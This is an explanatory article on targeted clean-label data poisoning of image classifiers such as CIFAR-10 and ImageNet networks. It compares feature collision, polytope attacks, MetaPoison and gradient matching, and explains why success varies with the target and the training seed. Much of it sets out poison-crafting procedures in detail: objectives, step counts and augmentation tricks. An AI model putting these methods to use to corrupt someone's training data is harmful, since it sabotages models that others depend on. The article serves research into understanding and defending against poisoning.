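# Why data poisoning succeeds on some target images and networks and not on others

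## What is targeted data poisoning, and when does an attack count as a success?

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. A targeted attack aims to change the model's answer on one input, such as a photograph that an image classifier should get wrong, while leaving its other answers unchanged. Poisoning predates deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms.

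*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the form of the attack on neural networks that most later work follows. In one of its motivating examples, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, but can send email to people inside the organisation whose mail supplies the filter's training data. For images, the attacker might post files on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them.

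Such attacks succeed far more often on some target images than on others, and poisons that work against one network may do little against another. Studies have repeatedly found both differences, but the reasons for them are less settled.

### One attack from start to finish

Most experiments on targeted data poisoning use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and truck, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

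*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. In one of them, the attacker picks a bird from the test images as the target image and chooses a wrong label for it, "dog". The attacker leaves the target image unchanged and slightly alters the pixels of the first 500 dog images in the training set. To find the right changes, the attacker trains separate networks, called surrogates, and adjusts the dog images until training on them pushes a surrogate towards the answer "dog" for the bird. The 500 altered images are the poisons, and "dog" is the poison class. The poisons still show dogs and keep the label "dog" when they go back among the 49,500 untouched images. The poison budget, meaning the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, is 1% here, which amounts to 10% of the dog images.

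Somebody else now trains a network, the victim, on the whole set, which does not include the bird. Training from scratch starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training program feeds in the images in small random batches, computes a loss that measures how wrong the answers are, and uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and Huang and colleagues trained each victim for 200 epochs.

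After training, a poisoned network's accuracy looks normal. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 networks on clean data, 72 with a 0.5% poison budget and 72 with a 5% budget. The three groups had indistinguishable curves for training accuracy and for validation accuracy (the share of held-out images classified correctly), which levelled off near 80%. The damage shows only when the network is given the target bird. With a 1% budget, poisoned ResNet20 networks classified the target birds as dogs in 72% of runs.

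### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is a test image that an attacker has altered to mislead a trained network. This kind of attack is also called evasion. Targeted poisoning requires access only to some of the training data, not to the test image.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, such as a small patch, in the training images and must later put the same trigger on any test image they want the network to misclassify.

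Availability attacks use poisoned data to broadly lower a model's accuracy. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics are usually enough to detect them, whereas a targeted attack barely changes those metrics.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

In a clean-label attack, every poison keeps its correct label and should look normal to a person who checks it. This rules out the simplest attack, which is to add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues observe that this would work because the network would memorise the target.

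Researchers enforce the second condition with a perturbation bound, ε. No colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 permits a change of about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same bound as 8/255. Huang and colleagues used ε = 8 but also allowed a small shift of the image's colours, so their poisons could differ more from the original images than ε = 8 alone permits. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ε for the budget instead, so its "ε = 1%" is not a limit on pixel changes.

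Attacks described as "clean" can visibly alter images. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-created several published attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, one method made a cat unrecognisable, and another covered an airplane in heavy noise at a bound of 25.5. They also object to using the budget to compare attacks. A budget of 1% means 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 but only 25 in a set of 2,500 images. When they held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, so two attacks with equal budgets are comparable only if their training sets are the same size.

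The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the limits on the images. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) mainly study a grey-box attacker, who knows the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not the random choices in its training: the starting weights, the order of the images, and the random crops and flips applied to them. A black-box attacker does not know the architecture either, so the poisons have to transfer, meaning they must succeed on a victim whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

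Papers use the term "white-box" less consistently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an attacker who has the victim's architecture, training data and weights. Xu and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows the data, architecture and training scheme, which is close to what Geiping and colleagues call grey-box.

An attacker can realistically have the victim's actual weights when the victim is fine-tuned, meaning that its owner takes a pretrained network, often a public one, and trains it a little further. The attacker can download the same network and make poisons for exactly those weights. In one such test, where only the last layer was retrained, Shafahi and colleagues succeeded on all 1,099 targets with a single poison per target. That task was unusually easy, with only two classes and more trainable weights than training images. When the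 victim is trained from scratch, the attacker has to make poisons for a network whose weights don't exist yet. On the from-scratch CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the same method succeeded 1.33% of the time.

### The larger data set and the networks

The second important data set is ImageNet, in the version made for a yearly recognition contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), it has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with between 732 and 1,300 training images in each class. An attacker who takes all the poisons from one class therefore has a maximum budget of about 0.1% of the training images. Geiping and colleagues used that budget to make networks label an otter "Labrador retriever". It is a tenth of the 1% usual on CIFAR-10, but it amounts to about 1,280 images, or practically every Labrador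 in the training set.

The victim models in these experiments are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. After many such layers, a final linear layer turns the result into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The network families differ mainly in how many layers they have and in two extra components.

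Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of a layer. For each filter it takes the outputs x over the current batch, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and a shift β that training adjusts:

γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

This keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer, so training can take larger steps. During training, an image's output and gradient also depend on the other images in its batch, so a poison's effect on the weights depends partly on the clean images batched with it. After training, the network uses fixed averages in place of μ and σ.

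A skip connection carries the input x around a block of layers and adds it to their output F(x), giving x + F(x). The layers then only have to compute a correction to x. During training, the gradient travels back along the same connection and can reach the early layers without passing through every layer in between, where it might shrink.

| Network | Build | Batch normalisation | Skip connections |
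|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Five convolutional layers and a linear layer | No | No |
| ConvNetBN | A similar six-layer network | Yes | No |
| VGG11, VGG13, VGG16 | A plain, wide stack of layers with 3-by-3 filters | Not in the original design; some later versions add it | No |
| ResNet-18, ResNet20, ResNet-34, ResNet50 | Blocks of layers, each with a shortcut around it | Yes | Yes |
| MobileNetV2 | Cheaper convolutions, meant for phones | Yes | In many blocks |

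Geiping and colleagues used the plain ConvNet and Huang and colleagues used the one with batch normalisation, so "the six-layer ConvNet" can mean either. The numbers in the VGG and ResNet names count layers with weights and don't reliably indicate a network's size. ResNet20, a slim design for CIFAR-10, has roughly 0.27 million weights, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million despite having fewer layers. The 2 in MobileNetV2 only marks the second version. Unlike ResNet and MobileNetV2, the original VGG has neither of the two components.

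### What counts as a success

After training, the experimenter runs the victim network on the target image and checks the label. The attack succeeds only if the label is "dog", the one the attacker wanted. It fails if the label is "bird", which is correct, or "cat", which is wrong but not the wanted label. Huang and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all apply this rule. Geiping and colleagues found that the target usually loses its correct label before it takes on the wanted one, so counting every error as a success would give higher rates.

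*MetaPoison* itself includes an exception, a variant called self-concealment, in which the attacker poisons bird images so that one particular bird is no longer classified as a bird, and any wrong label counts as a success. At a budget of 10%, the success rates were 100% for birds and 95% for airplanes. These rates are not comparable with those for the stricter goal.

The yes-or-no result of an attack depends on a continuous quantity, the adversarial loss, which falls as the victim network comes closer to giving the target the label the attacker wants. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the loss is below zero exactly when the attack succeeds. For one target bird at a 0.5% budget, the losses of their 72 victims were close to zero, some above and some below. The attack therefore succeeded on some networks and failed on others with nearly the same loss.

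The rule can count a mistake as a success even if the network would have made it without poisoning. A network with 80% validation accuracy mislabels one test image in five without any attack, and it labels some birds as dogs. If one of those birds were the target, the attack would count as a success. Huang and colleagues guard against this by counting the labels that unpoisoned networks give the same birds, and most of those labels were "bird".

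A success also applies only to the exact target image, not to the object in it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time in a fine-tuning baseline, but only 7% of the time when they flipped the target image left to right.

The attack success rate is the share of trained victims that give the target the wanted label. A single published rate depends on a long list of choices:

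- The target image. Huang and colleagues took the first ten of a class in the test set; others draw at random.
- The class pair. Early studies leaned on a few pairs, such as frog poisons against an airplane, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that rates changed dramatically once they drew pairs at random.
- The poison set: which training images the attacker alters, how many, within what bound, and from what random start.
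- The architecture of the surrogate and that of the victim.
- The training settings, including the size of the training set, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and whether the trainer crops and flips images at random. These often change along with the architecture. Geiping and colleagues started their ResNets at a learning rate of 0.1 and their ConvNet, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 at 0.01, so a comparison between those networks is partly a comparison between learning rates.
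- The random seed of the victim's training, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the images.

Research groups average over these choices in different ways. Huang and colleagues typically attacked ten targets and trained six victims for each. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target, class pair and poisons on CIFAR-10, and trained eight victims for each. They computed error bars from the ten averages, which is sensible because eight victims with the same target are not eight independent tests of the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with a new target.

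The average success rate alone does not show how the failures are distributed across target images. If an attack succeeds on 50% of sixty victims, six for each of ten birds, it could be that every bird is classified as "dog" in three of its six runs, or that five birds are classified as "dog" every time and the other five never are.

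## How are the poisoned images made?

Some of those failures come from the attacker's method, because every way of making poisons depends on a guess about the network that the victim will train. The earliest attacks assume that the attacker already has most of that network. Two later methods, MetaPoison and gradient matching, assume much less, and most of the evidence about which targets and architectures are vulnerable comes from tests of them.

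### The two-level problem

In the bird example, the attacker wants to alter 500 dog images so that a network trained on them labels one bird "dog". Let xᵢ be the training images, yᵢ their labels, Δᵢ the change to image i, and θ the network's weights. Let t be the target image and w the label the attacker wants for it. The loss ℓ is low when the network gives an image the stated label. The attacker has to

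choose Δ to minimise ℓ(t, w; θ*(Δ)), changing no pixel value by more than ε,

where θ*(Δ) stands for the weights that the victim ends up with. Those weights solve the victim's own problem:

choose θ to minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The perturbation Δᵢ is zero for the 49,500 images outside the poison budget. Choosing the poisons is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's minimisation contains the victim's. The target does not appear in the victim's problem, so the attacker can affect how the network classifies it only through the weights. To test one set of poisons, the attacker has to train a whole network.

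Geiping and colleagues note that researchers have solved the problem directly for simple models such as support vector machines. The problem is harder for deep networks. To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the final adversarial loss. That calculation runs back through every training step, which would mean roughly 100,000 steps in the set-up of Huang and colleagues, and numerical errors grow along the way. The victim's problem also has many solutions, and the one the victim reaches depends on starting weights and an image order that the attacker does not know.

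Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, state that nobody can solve the problem exactly for networks trained from scratch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, removed one of the obstacles with an algorithm that computes exact gradients through a full training run. The direct method would need terabytes of storage even for a toy task, so the algorithm saves only a few checkpoints and reruns the training between them.

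With standard training routines, though, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. They became useful only after the researchers redesigned the training routine so that its result changed more smoothly with the data. An availability attack built this way, which had no single target image, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%. The algorithm also requires a fixed image order and fixed values for everything else that is random in training, so its gradient is exact for one run, and the victim's run will be different.

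### Placing poisons in feature space

Feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, avoids the bilevel problem by assuming that most of the network will not change. If an image goes through a network and stops just before the last layer, the result is a list of numbers, the image's features. The last layer separates the classes in this feature space with flat boundaries. The attacker takes an ordinary dog image b and looks for a poison p that resembles the dog in its pixels but has the features of the target bird:

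p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of x, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. At each iteration, the algorithm adjusts the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the bird's, then replaces the image with a weighted average of itself and the original dog image.

A victim who retrains only the last layer now has a training image labelled "dog" at the bird's position in feature space. To classify that image as a dog, the retrained layer has to rotate its decision boundary, which puts the bird on the dog side too. When Shafahi and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

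The same trick failed when the victim retrained every layer, because retraining on the poisoned images repaired the flaws in the early layers that the poison had exploited. The boundary moved by only fractions of a degree. Instead, the early layers changed so that a poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed among those of the other airplanes.

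To get around this, they blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 poisons. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the targets were birds and the poisons were dog images. But even those victims started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten more epochs. Against victims trained from scratch, feature collision failed at every budget Huang and colleagues tried. The attacker needs the victim's network and its weights, though not its training data, and the method works only if those weights barely change during training.

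*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) presents Convex Polytope, an attack designed to work without the victim network's exact weights. Two networks arrange the same images differently in feature space, so a poison that coincides with the target image in one network may lie far from it in another. Convex Polytope therefore uses several poisons, typically five, and places them around the target instead of on top of it.

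The attack relies on a theorem about linear classifiers. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, then every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "dog" also labels the target "dog". This holds because each class of a linear classifier occupies a convex region, which contains every such average of its points. Conversely, if the target's features are not such an average, some flat boundary separates the target from the poisons, and the attack fails on a classifier with that boundary.

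The attacker therefore minimises the distance between the target and the nearest weighted average, added up over a set of surrogate networks:

Σₘ ‖φₘ(t) − Σⱼ cₘⱼ φₘ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φₘ(t)‖²

φₘ gives the features in surrogate m, pⱼ is poison j, and the averaging weights cₘⱼ may differ from one surrogate to the next. The program finds the best averaging weights for the current images, takes one gradient step on the pixels, clips them to the perturbation bound, and repeats. The largest set of surrogates had 18 networks, from six architectures with three settings of dropout each. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, so the poisons face a slightly different network at every step.

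Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bullseye Polytope* that the loss reaches zero as soon as the target is just inside the polytope, so nothing moves the target further in. A small difference between the surrogates and the victim can then put it outside again. To prevent this, they fixed every averaging weight at 1/k for k poisons, which pulls the target towards the centre and also removes the slow search for the weights.

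When victims fine-tuned all their layers, this raised the average success rate 18.25 percentage points above Convex Polytope's. To check whether centring was the reason, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of uneven fixed weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more even, especially on architectures that none of the surrogates used.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that either attack will work if the victim's features differ too much from the surrogates', or if the victim mislabels the poisons themselves. In a test by Aghakhani and colleagues with five poisons per target, the fine-tuned victims classified only about 84% of the poisons correctly. Both attacks also need surrogates trained on data similar to the victim's. When the surrogates and the victim had no training images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. If the victim fine-tunes every layer,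 the attacker also has to build the polytope in several layers at once. When Zhu and colleagues built it in the last layer alone, the attack almost never succeeded.

Attacks like Bullseye Polytope were designed for a stable feature extractor, but a victim trained from scratch has no feature space yet when the attacker makes the poisons. The attacks sometimes work on these victims, but not reliably. When Geiping and colleagues put the Bullseye objective into their own attack framework, it succeeded on 3.75% of ResNet-18 victims, against 90% for gradient matching. The same objective reached 78.75% on a shallow ConvNet, with a looser perturbation bound. Aghakhani and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope had the highest from-scratch success rate, 44%, in a benchmark on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

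### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison returns to the bilevel problem and cuts it short. Instead of following training to its end, Huang and colleagues ask how the current poisons would affect the target after two more training steps. Starting from a surrogate's weights θ₀, with T for the training loss on the data including the poisons, A for the adversarial loss, and X for the poisons' pixels, the calculation is:

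θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇T(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇T(θ₁)

new X = X − η · (gradient of A(θ₂) with respect to X)

α is the learning rate, and η sets how far the pixels move. The pixels affect θ₁ and θ₂, which affect the adversarial loss, so the gradient in the last line runs back through only two training steps.

Poisons made on a single surrogate overfit to that network's weights at that epoch and fail on a newly trained victim. The full procedure therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training, with the youngest at its random starting weights and the others an epoch apart. One round goes like this:

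1. The attacker copies each surrogate and trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the current poisons.
2. The attacker measures the adversarial loss of each copy on the target and averages the 24 results.
3. The attacker changes the poisons' pixels to lower this average, and clips any change that exceeds the bounds on pixels and colours.
4. The attacker trains the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that has reached the last epoch in the range starts again from new random weights.

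After 60 rounds, the attacker has tuned the poisons against networks with many different starting weights at every stage of early training. This variety is meant to compensate for not knowing the victim's random seed. The method still assumes that the attacker has a training set much like the victim's and trains the surrogates in a similar way.

Huang and colleagues compared the two-step look-ahead with other lengths. They found that a single step made weaker poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve steps did slightly better. They argue that a long look-ahead would accumulate numerical error and tie the poisons to one particular training run.

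One experiment shows how poisons made by looking only two training steps ahead can affect a whole training run. With frogs as poisons, an airplane as the target and a 10% budget, the average adversarial loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 while the attacker was making the poisons. It never fell below zero, the level at which the target takes the wanted label, so a typical surrogate still didn't give the airplane that label after two steps of training on the poisons. Victims trained on the same poisons for a full run did mislabel the airplane, because thousands of small pushes in the same direction added up.

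The loss on the surrogates stopped falling after about 25 rounds, but the poisons' effect on newly trained victims kept growing up to 200 rounds, so an attacker can't judge a set of poisons from the surrogates' loss alone. The method can probably reach higher success rates than those Huang and colleagues report after their usual 60 rounds.

MetaPoison does not work by feature collision. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features from a successful attack on a fine-tuned network, the five poisons were far from the target, but the target had still moved into the poison class after training.

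They also found that an attack works better if the attacker makes more poisons than the budget allows and then uses a random subset. For one target bird, 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 gave lower adversarial losses than 500 poisons made as a complete set. Their main experiments at different budgets used such subsets.

### Matching gradients

A copy of the target bird image labeled "dog" would be an effective poison because, whenever the victim trained on it, the gradient would move the network's weights towards classifying the bird as a dog. Geiping and colleagues make poisoned images of dogs that change the weights in nearly the same way but don't contain the bird.

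Their attack uses a surrogate that has finished training on clean data, and keeps its weights θ fixed. Two gradients matter. One is ∇A, the gradient of the adversarial loss, which the mislabelled bird would produce. The other is G, the sum of the training gradients from all the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker changes the poisons' pixels to minimise

B = 1 − (∇A · G) / (‖∇A‖ ‖G‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. B is therefore 0 when the directions match exactly. The gradients are taken over the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of one layer.

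Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients, which vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues matched lengths as well as directions, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. But matching both worked better in networks with less than a quarter of ResNet-18's usual width.

To make the poisons, the attacker picks images from the poison class and adds a small random perturbation to each. The attacker then takes 250 steps to lower B, clipping the perturbations to the bound ε after each step. Stopping after 50 steps cut the success rate to 40%. Because the result depends on the random start, the attacker repeats the whole process eight times, called restarts, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B.

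Victims usually crop and flip their training images at random, which can spoil a finely tuned perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and ε = 16, gradient matching that didn't account for this succeeded every time on victims that did no cropping or flipping, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that did. Geiping and colleagues therefore shift, crop and flip the poisons at random at every step, and calculate how each pixel affects B through those operations. They call this differentiable data augmentation, and it raised the 32.5% success rate to 91.25%.

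The attacker needs only one trained network and the images to be altered, which is less than MetaPoison requires. For ImageNet, the network can be a public download. In its basic form, the attack assumes that this network has the same architecture as the victim's. It is less sensitive to the rest of the victim's data. Geiping and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by deleting images at random, poisoned or not, from the victim's training set. The attack succeeded in all five runs after they deleted half the images, and in three of five after they deleted 70%.

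### Why matching at one point might steer a whole training run

The attacker matches the gradients at one set of weights, but the victim's network starts training from different weights and passes through thousands of other sets. Geiping and colleagues offer a proposition, which they call adversarial descent, to explain when the attack can still work.

Let T be the victim's full training loss and A the adversarial loss, and let the victim take a plain gradient step, θ − α∇T. Assume that A cannot fall below some floor, and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. Write cos for the cosine similarity of ∇A and ∇T. A standard inequality then gives

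A(after) ≤ A(before) − α ‖∇A‖ ‖∇T‖ cos + α² L ‖∇T‖²

The middle term is the reduction in A that comes from moving in a direction that suits the attacker. The last term limits how much the curvature of A can undo. The reduction is larger when

α L < cos · ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇T‖

As long as the cosine is positive and the steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the adversarial loss. The ratio of the two gradient lengths is upside down in the printed proposition but correct in the proof.

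The proposition also covers the end of training. If the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, ‖∇A‖ should shrink to zero, meaning the victim settles where small changes to the weights no longer lower the adversarial loss. This follows because A is bounded below, so the reductions in A have a finite sum and must shrink to zero.

This half of the argument has a gap, because the reductions in adversarial loss shrink as the victim's training steps shrink. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, a training loss of (θ − ½)² and an adversarial loss of (θ − 1)². With small steps, the two gradients point the same way throughout training, but θ settles at ½ and never reaches 1, where the adversarial loss is lowest. The proposition explains why aligned gradients help the attacker, but it does not guarantee that the target ends up with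 the wrong label.

Its strongest assumption, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gradients stay aligned for almost all of training. The attacker aligns them at only one set of weights, and controls only the poisons' share of the gradient, while ∇T also includes the 99% of images that are clean. The argument that alignment carries over to other weights begins with a poison whose perturbation is unlimited. The best such poison would be a copy of the target, and its gradient would match at any weights. A poison within the bound can presumably keep part of that property, but how much has to be measured.

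Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with poisons and one without. For each network, they computed the cosine between ∇A and the gradient of every batch, and averaged the results over each epoch. Early in training the average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, so ordinary training was moving that network away from the wrong label.

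Geiping and colleagues consider the sign of the gradient alignment more important than its size, since many batches contain one poison or none. At a 1% budget and 128 images per batch, the average is 1.3 poisons. The average alignment over an epoch can be positive even if many steps go in the opposite direction, so the measurement supports a weaker version of the assumption, in which the gradients agree on average. The measurement also comes from an attack that worked. Geiping and colleagues do not report the same curves for targets that resist poisoning, which would show whether alignment breaks down when attacks fail.

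### What the attacks cost

| Method | Surrogates | Task | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | 18 | 5 poisons, CIFAR-10 | 1,002 minutes |
| Bullseye Polytope | 18 | 5 poisons, CIFAR-10 | 47 minutes |
| MetaPoison | 24 | 500 poisons, CIFAR-10 | About 6 GPU-hours |
| Gradient matching | 1 | ImageNet | Under 4 GPU-hours |

The times come from different graphics cards and don't all include the same work. MetaPoison's six hours include training the surrogates, and would drop to five with saved surrogates. The time for gradient matching doesn't include training the surrogate, because the attacker downloads one that is already trained.

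MetaPoison takes far more computation than gradient matching. It goes through the whole training set repeatedly, which Geiping and colleagues estimate takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Gradient matching processes only the poisons. If they make up 1% of the training set, 250 steps with eight restarts process as many images as about 20 epochs, although each image takes more computation than in ordinary training. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days, about 3,000 times as long as gradient matching. MetaPoison is therefore impractical at that scale.

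An experiment needs computation both to make the poisons and to train a new victim network for each test of them. Geiping and colleagues trained eight victims for each set of poisons on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet, so their ImageNet results give almost no information about how much the outcome varies between victims of the same attack.

### Later methods

*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) refines these attacks to handle the randomness of the victim's training. It searches near the weights of a poisoned surrogate network for the weights at which the poisons work worst, then improves the poisons against that version of the network. The search stays within one architecture, so it does not directly prepare the poisons for a different one.

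Souri and colleagues changed the starting images instead. Most attacks perturb images picked at random from the poison class, although some images make much better poisons than others. Souri and colleagues generate new ones with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. At each step they nudge the picture towards a low gradient-matching loss. The results still look like ordinary members of the poison class, but often share the target's colours. The attacker then runs gradient matching on these images and keeps the best. Souri and colleagues report much higher success rates than gradient matching alone, with far fewer poisons. Their attack requires a different kind of access, because the attacker has to contribute new images rather than alter ones already in the set.

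No trigger-free targeted attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced the older methods. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching in their 2025 experiments. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on removing poisons from training data, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its representative targeted attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a clean-label attack that adds a fixed pattern to the training images and needs no surrogate or optimisation. But it is a backdoor attack, so the attacker must also add the pattern to the test image.

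## How much does the result change when the same attack is repeated?

To repeat a poisoning attack, either the attacker makes the poisons again with a new random seed, keeping the target and the training images the same, or the experimenter trains a new victim on the same poisons. Huang and colleagues did both for one target bird. Remaking the poisons hardly changed the success rate, but retraining the victim often turned a success into a failure.

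### Six sets of poisons for one bird

Huang and colleagues made six sets of MetaPoison images for the bird, changing only the random seed. Each set altered the same 500 dog images, or 1% of the training data. They trained 300 victim networks on each set and plotted a histogram of the victims' adversarial losses for each. The six histograms overlapped almost perfectly.

The centre of each histogram was close to zero, the boundary between success and failure. About half of the victims labelled the bird "dog". The success rate was therefore stable at around 50%, but the result for any single victim was close to a coin toss.

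The results were also stable when the 500 poisons came from larger sets of 5,000. Six repetitions, again with 300 victims each, gave overlapping histograms.

Both tests used the same bird, the same poison class and the same 500 dog images. The seed used to make the poisons mattered little in this case. The tests do not show what would happen if the attacker altered 500 other dog images, or whether poisons for other targets are equally repeatable.

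### How the loss develops during training

The same bird was the target in the experiment with 72 ResNet20 victims at each of three poison budgets. The accuracy curves did not reveal the poisoning, but the adversarial loss on the bird did. All the networks started at roughly the same loss and then separated into three groups:

- Without poisons, the loss rose to about 12, and every network ended well above zero.
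- With a 5% budget, it fell to about −6, and nearly every network ended below zero.
- With a 0.5% budget, it fell slightly and then hovered around zero for the rest of training.

The victim's seed made almost no difference to the label at a budget of 0% or 5%, but it determined the label at 0.5%. The loss varied from seed to seed at every budget. 0.5% was the only budget at which the average loss was close enough to zero for this variation to change the label.

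The curves also fluctuated a lot from one training step to the next, which Huang and colleagues expected because each curve tracks a single image. For a victim near zero, stopping training slightly earlier or later might therefore change the label.

### From a loss to a success rate

A simple calculation shows how a stable success rate can go together with unpredictable single results. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that the final adversarial losses of many victims follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The attack succeeds when the loss is below zero, so

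success rate = Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Mean loss μ | Success rate | Chance that two victims give different results |
|---|---|---|
| +σ | 16% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −σ | 84% | 27% |
| −2σ | 98% | 4% |

The target, the poisons and the victim's architecture determine the attack's average result, and the random seeds make results vary around it. Repeating the attack doesn't change the average, so the success rate stays the same, but the result varies randomly from one victim to the next.

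The success rate is most sensitive to the mean, μ, when μ is near zero. Lowering μ by a quarter of σ raises the rate from 50% to 60% if μ was 0, but only from 98% to 99% if μ was −2σ. With an easier target, six sets of poisons could have differed noticeably in strength and still all succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The borderline bird was therefore a demanding test of stability, although Huang and colleagues did not choose it for that reason.

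*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on how training data affects a model's outputs, similarly splits a trained model's output into an expected value, which depends on the training data, and noise from the training run, which averages to zero.

Changing the training data can also change how much results vary between training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models determined by the data set. In a set of handwritten digits, they found training images whose removal greatly changed the variance of a model's output but barely changed its mean.

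Poisons might do the same, and a wider spread would push every success rate towards 50%. If σ doubled while μ stayed the same, a rate of 84% would fall to 69%, and a rate of 16% would rise to 31%. More randomness in training would therefore raise an attacker's chances against resistant targets and lower them against easy ones.

An attacker can try to lower the average loss, as in MetaPoison, or the highest losses, as in the worst-case search in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*.

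### Why two victims of the same poisons differ

Networks trained on clean data also differ in how they label individual images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The networks labeled one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. With so many runs, those rates are precise to a fraction of a percentage point, but they are of little help in predicting how the next network will label either image.

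Overall accuracy varied much less, averaging 94.42% with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, because mistakes on different images were almost independent and averaged out over the 10,000 test images. For example, 21.83% of the networks labelled both of the images above correctly, close to the 21.97% expected if mistakes on them were independent. A targeted attack depends on a single image, so averaging does not reduce the variation in its result.

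*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also reports substantial disagreement between repeated runs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The disagreement was higher for misclassified images but also occurred for correctly classified ones.

Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters more, the starting weights or the order of the images. Jordan used separate seeds for the starting weights, the image order, and the random crops and flips, then changed one seed at a time and kept the other two fixed.

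After one epoch, changing only one of the three sources produced 25–40% less variance in accuracy than changing all three. After 64 epochs, changing any one of them produced almost as much variance as changing all three. The standard deviation was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights changed and 0.160 when everything changed. Fixing one or two of the sources would therefore have barely reduced the variation between the longer runs.

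A tiny change at the start of training has nearly the same effect as a new seed. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with completely different seeds.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end on the same images in the same order. When they made the change early, altering a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, as shown by the higher training loss of networks with weights halfway between the two. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, so the architecture may influence σ as well as μ.

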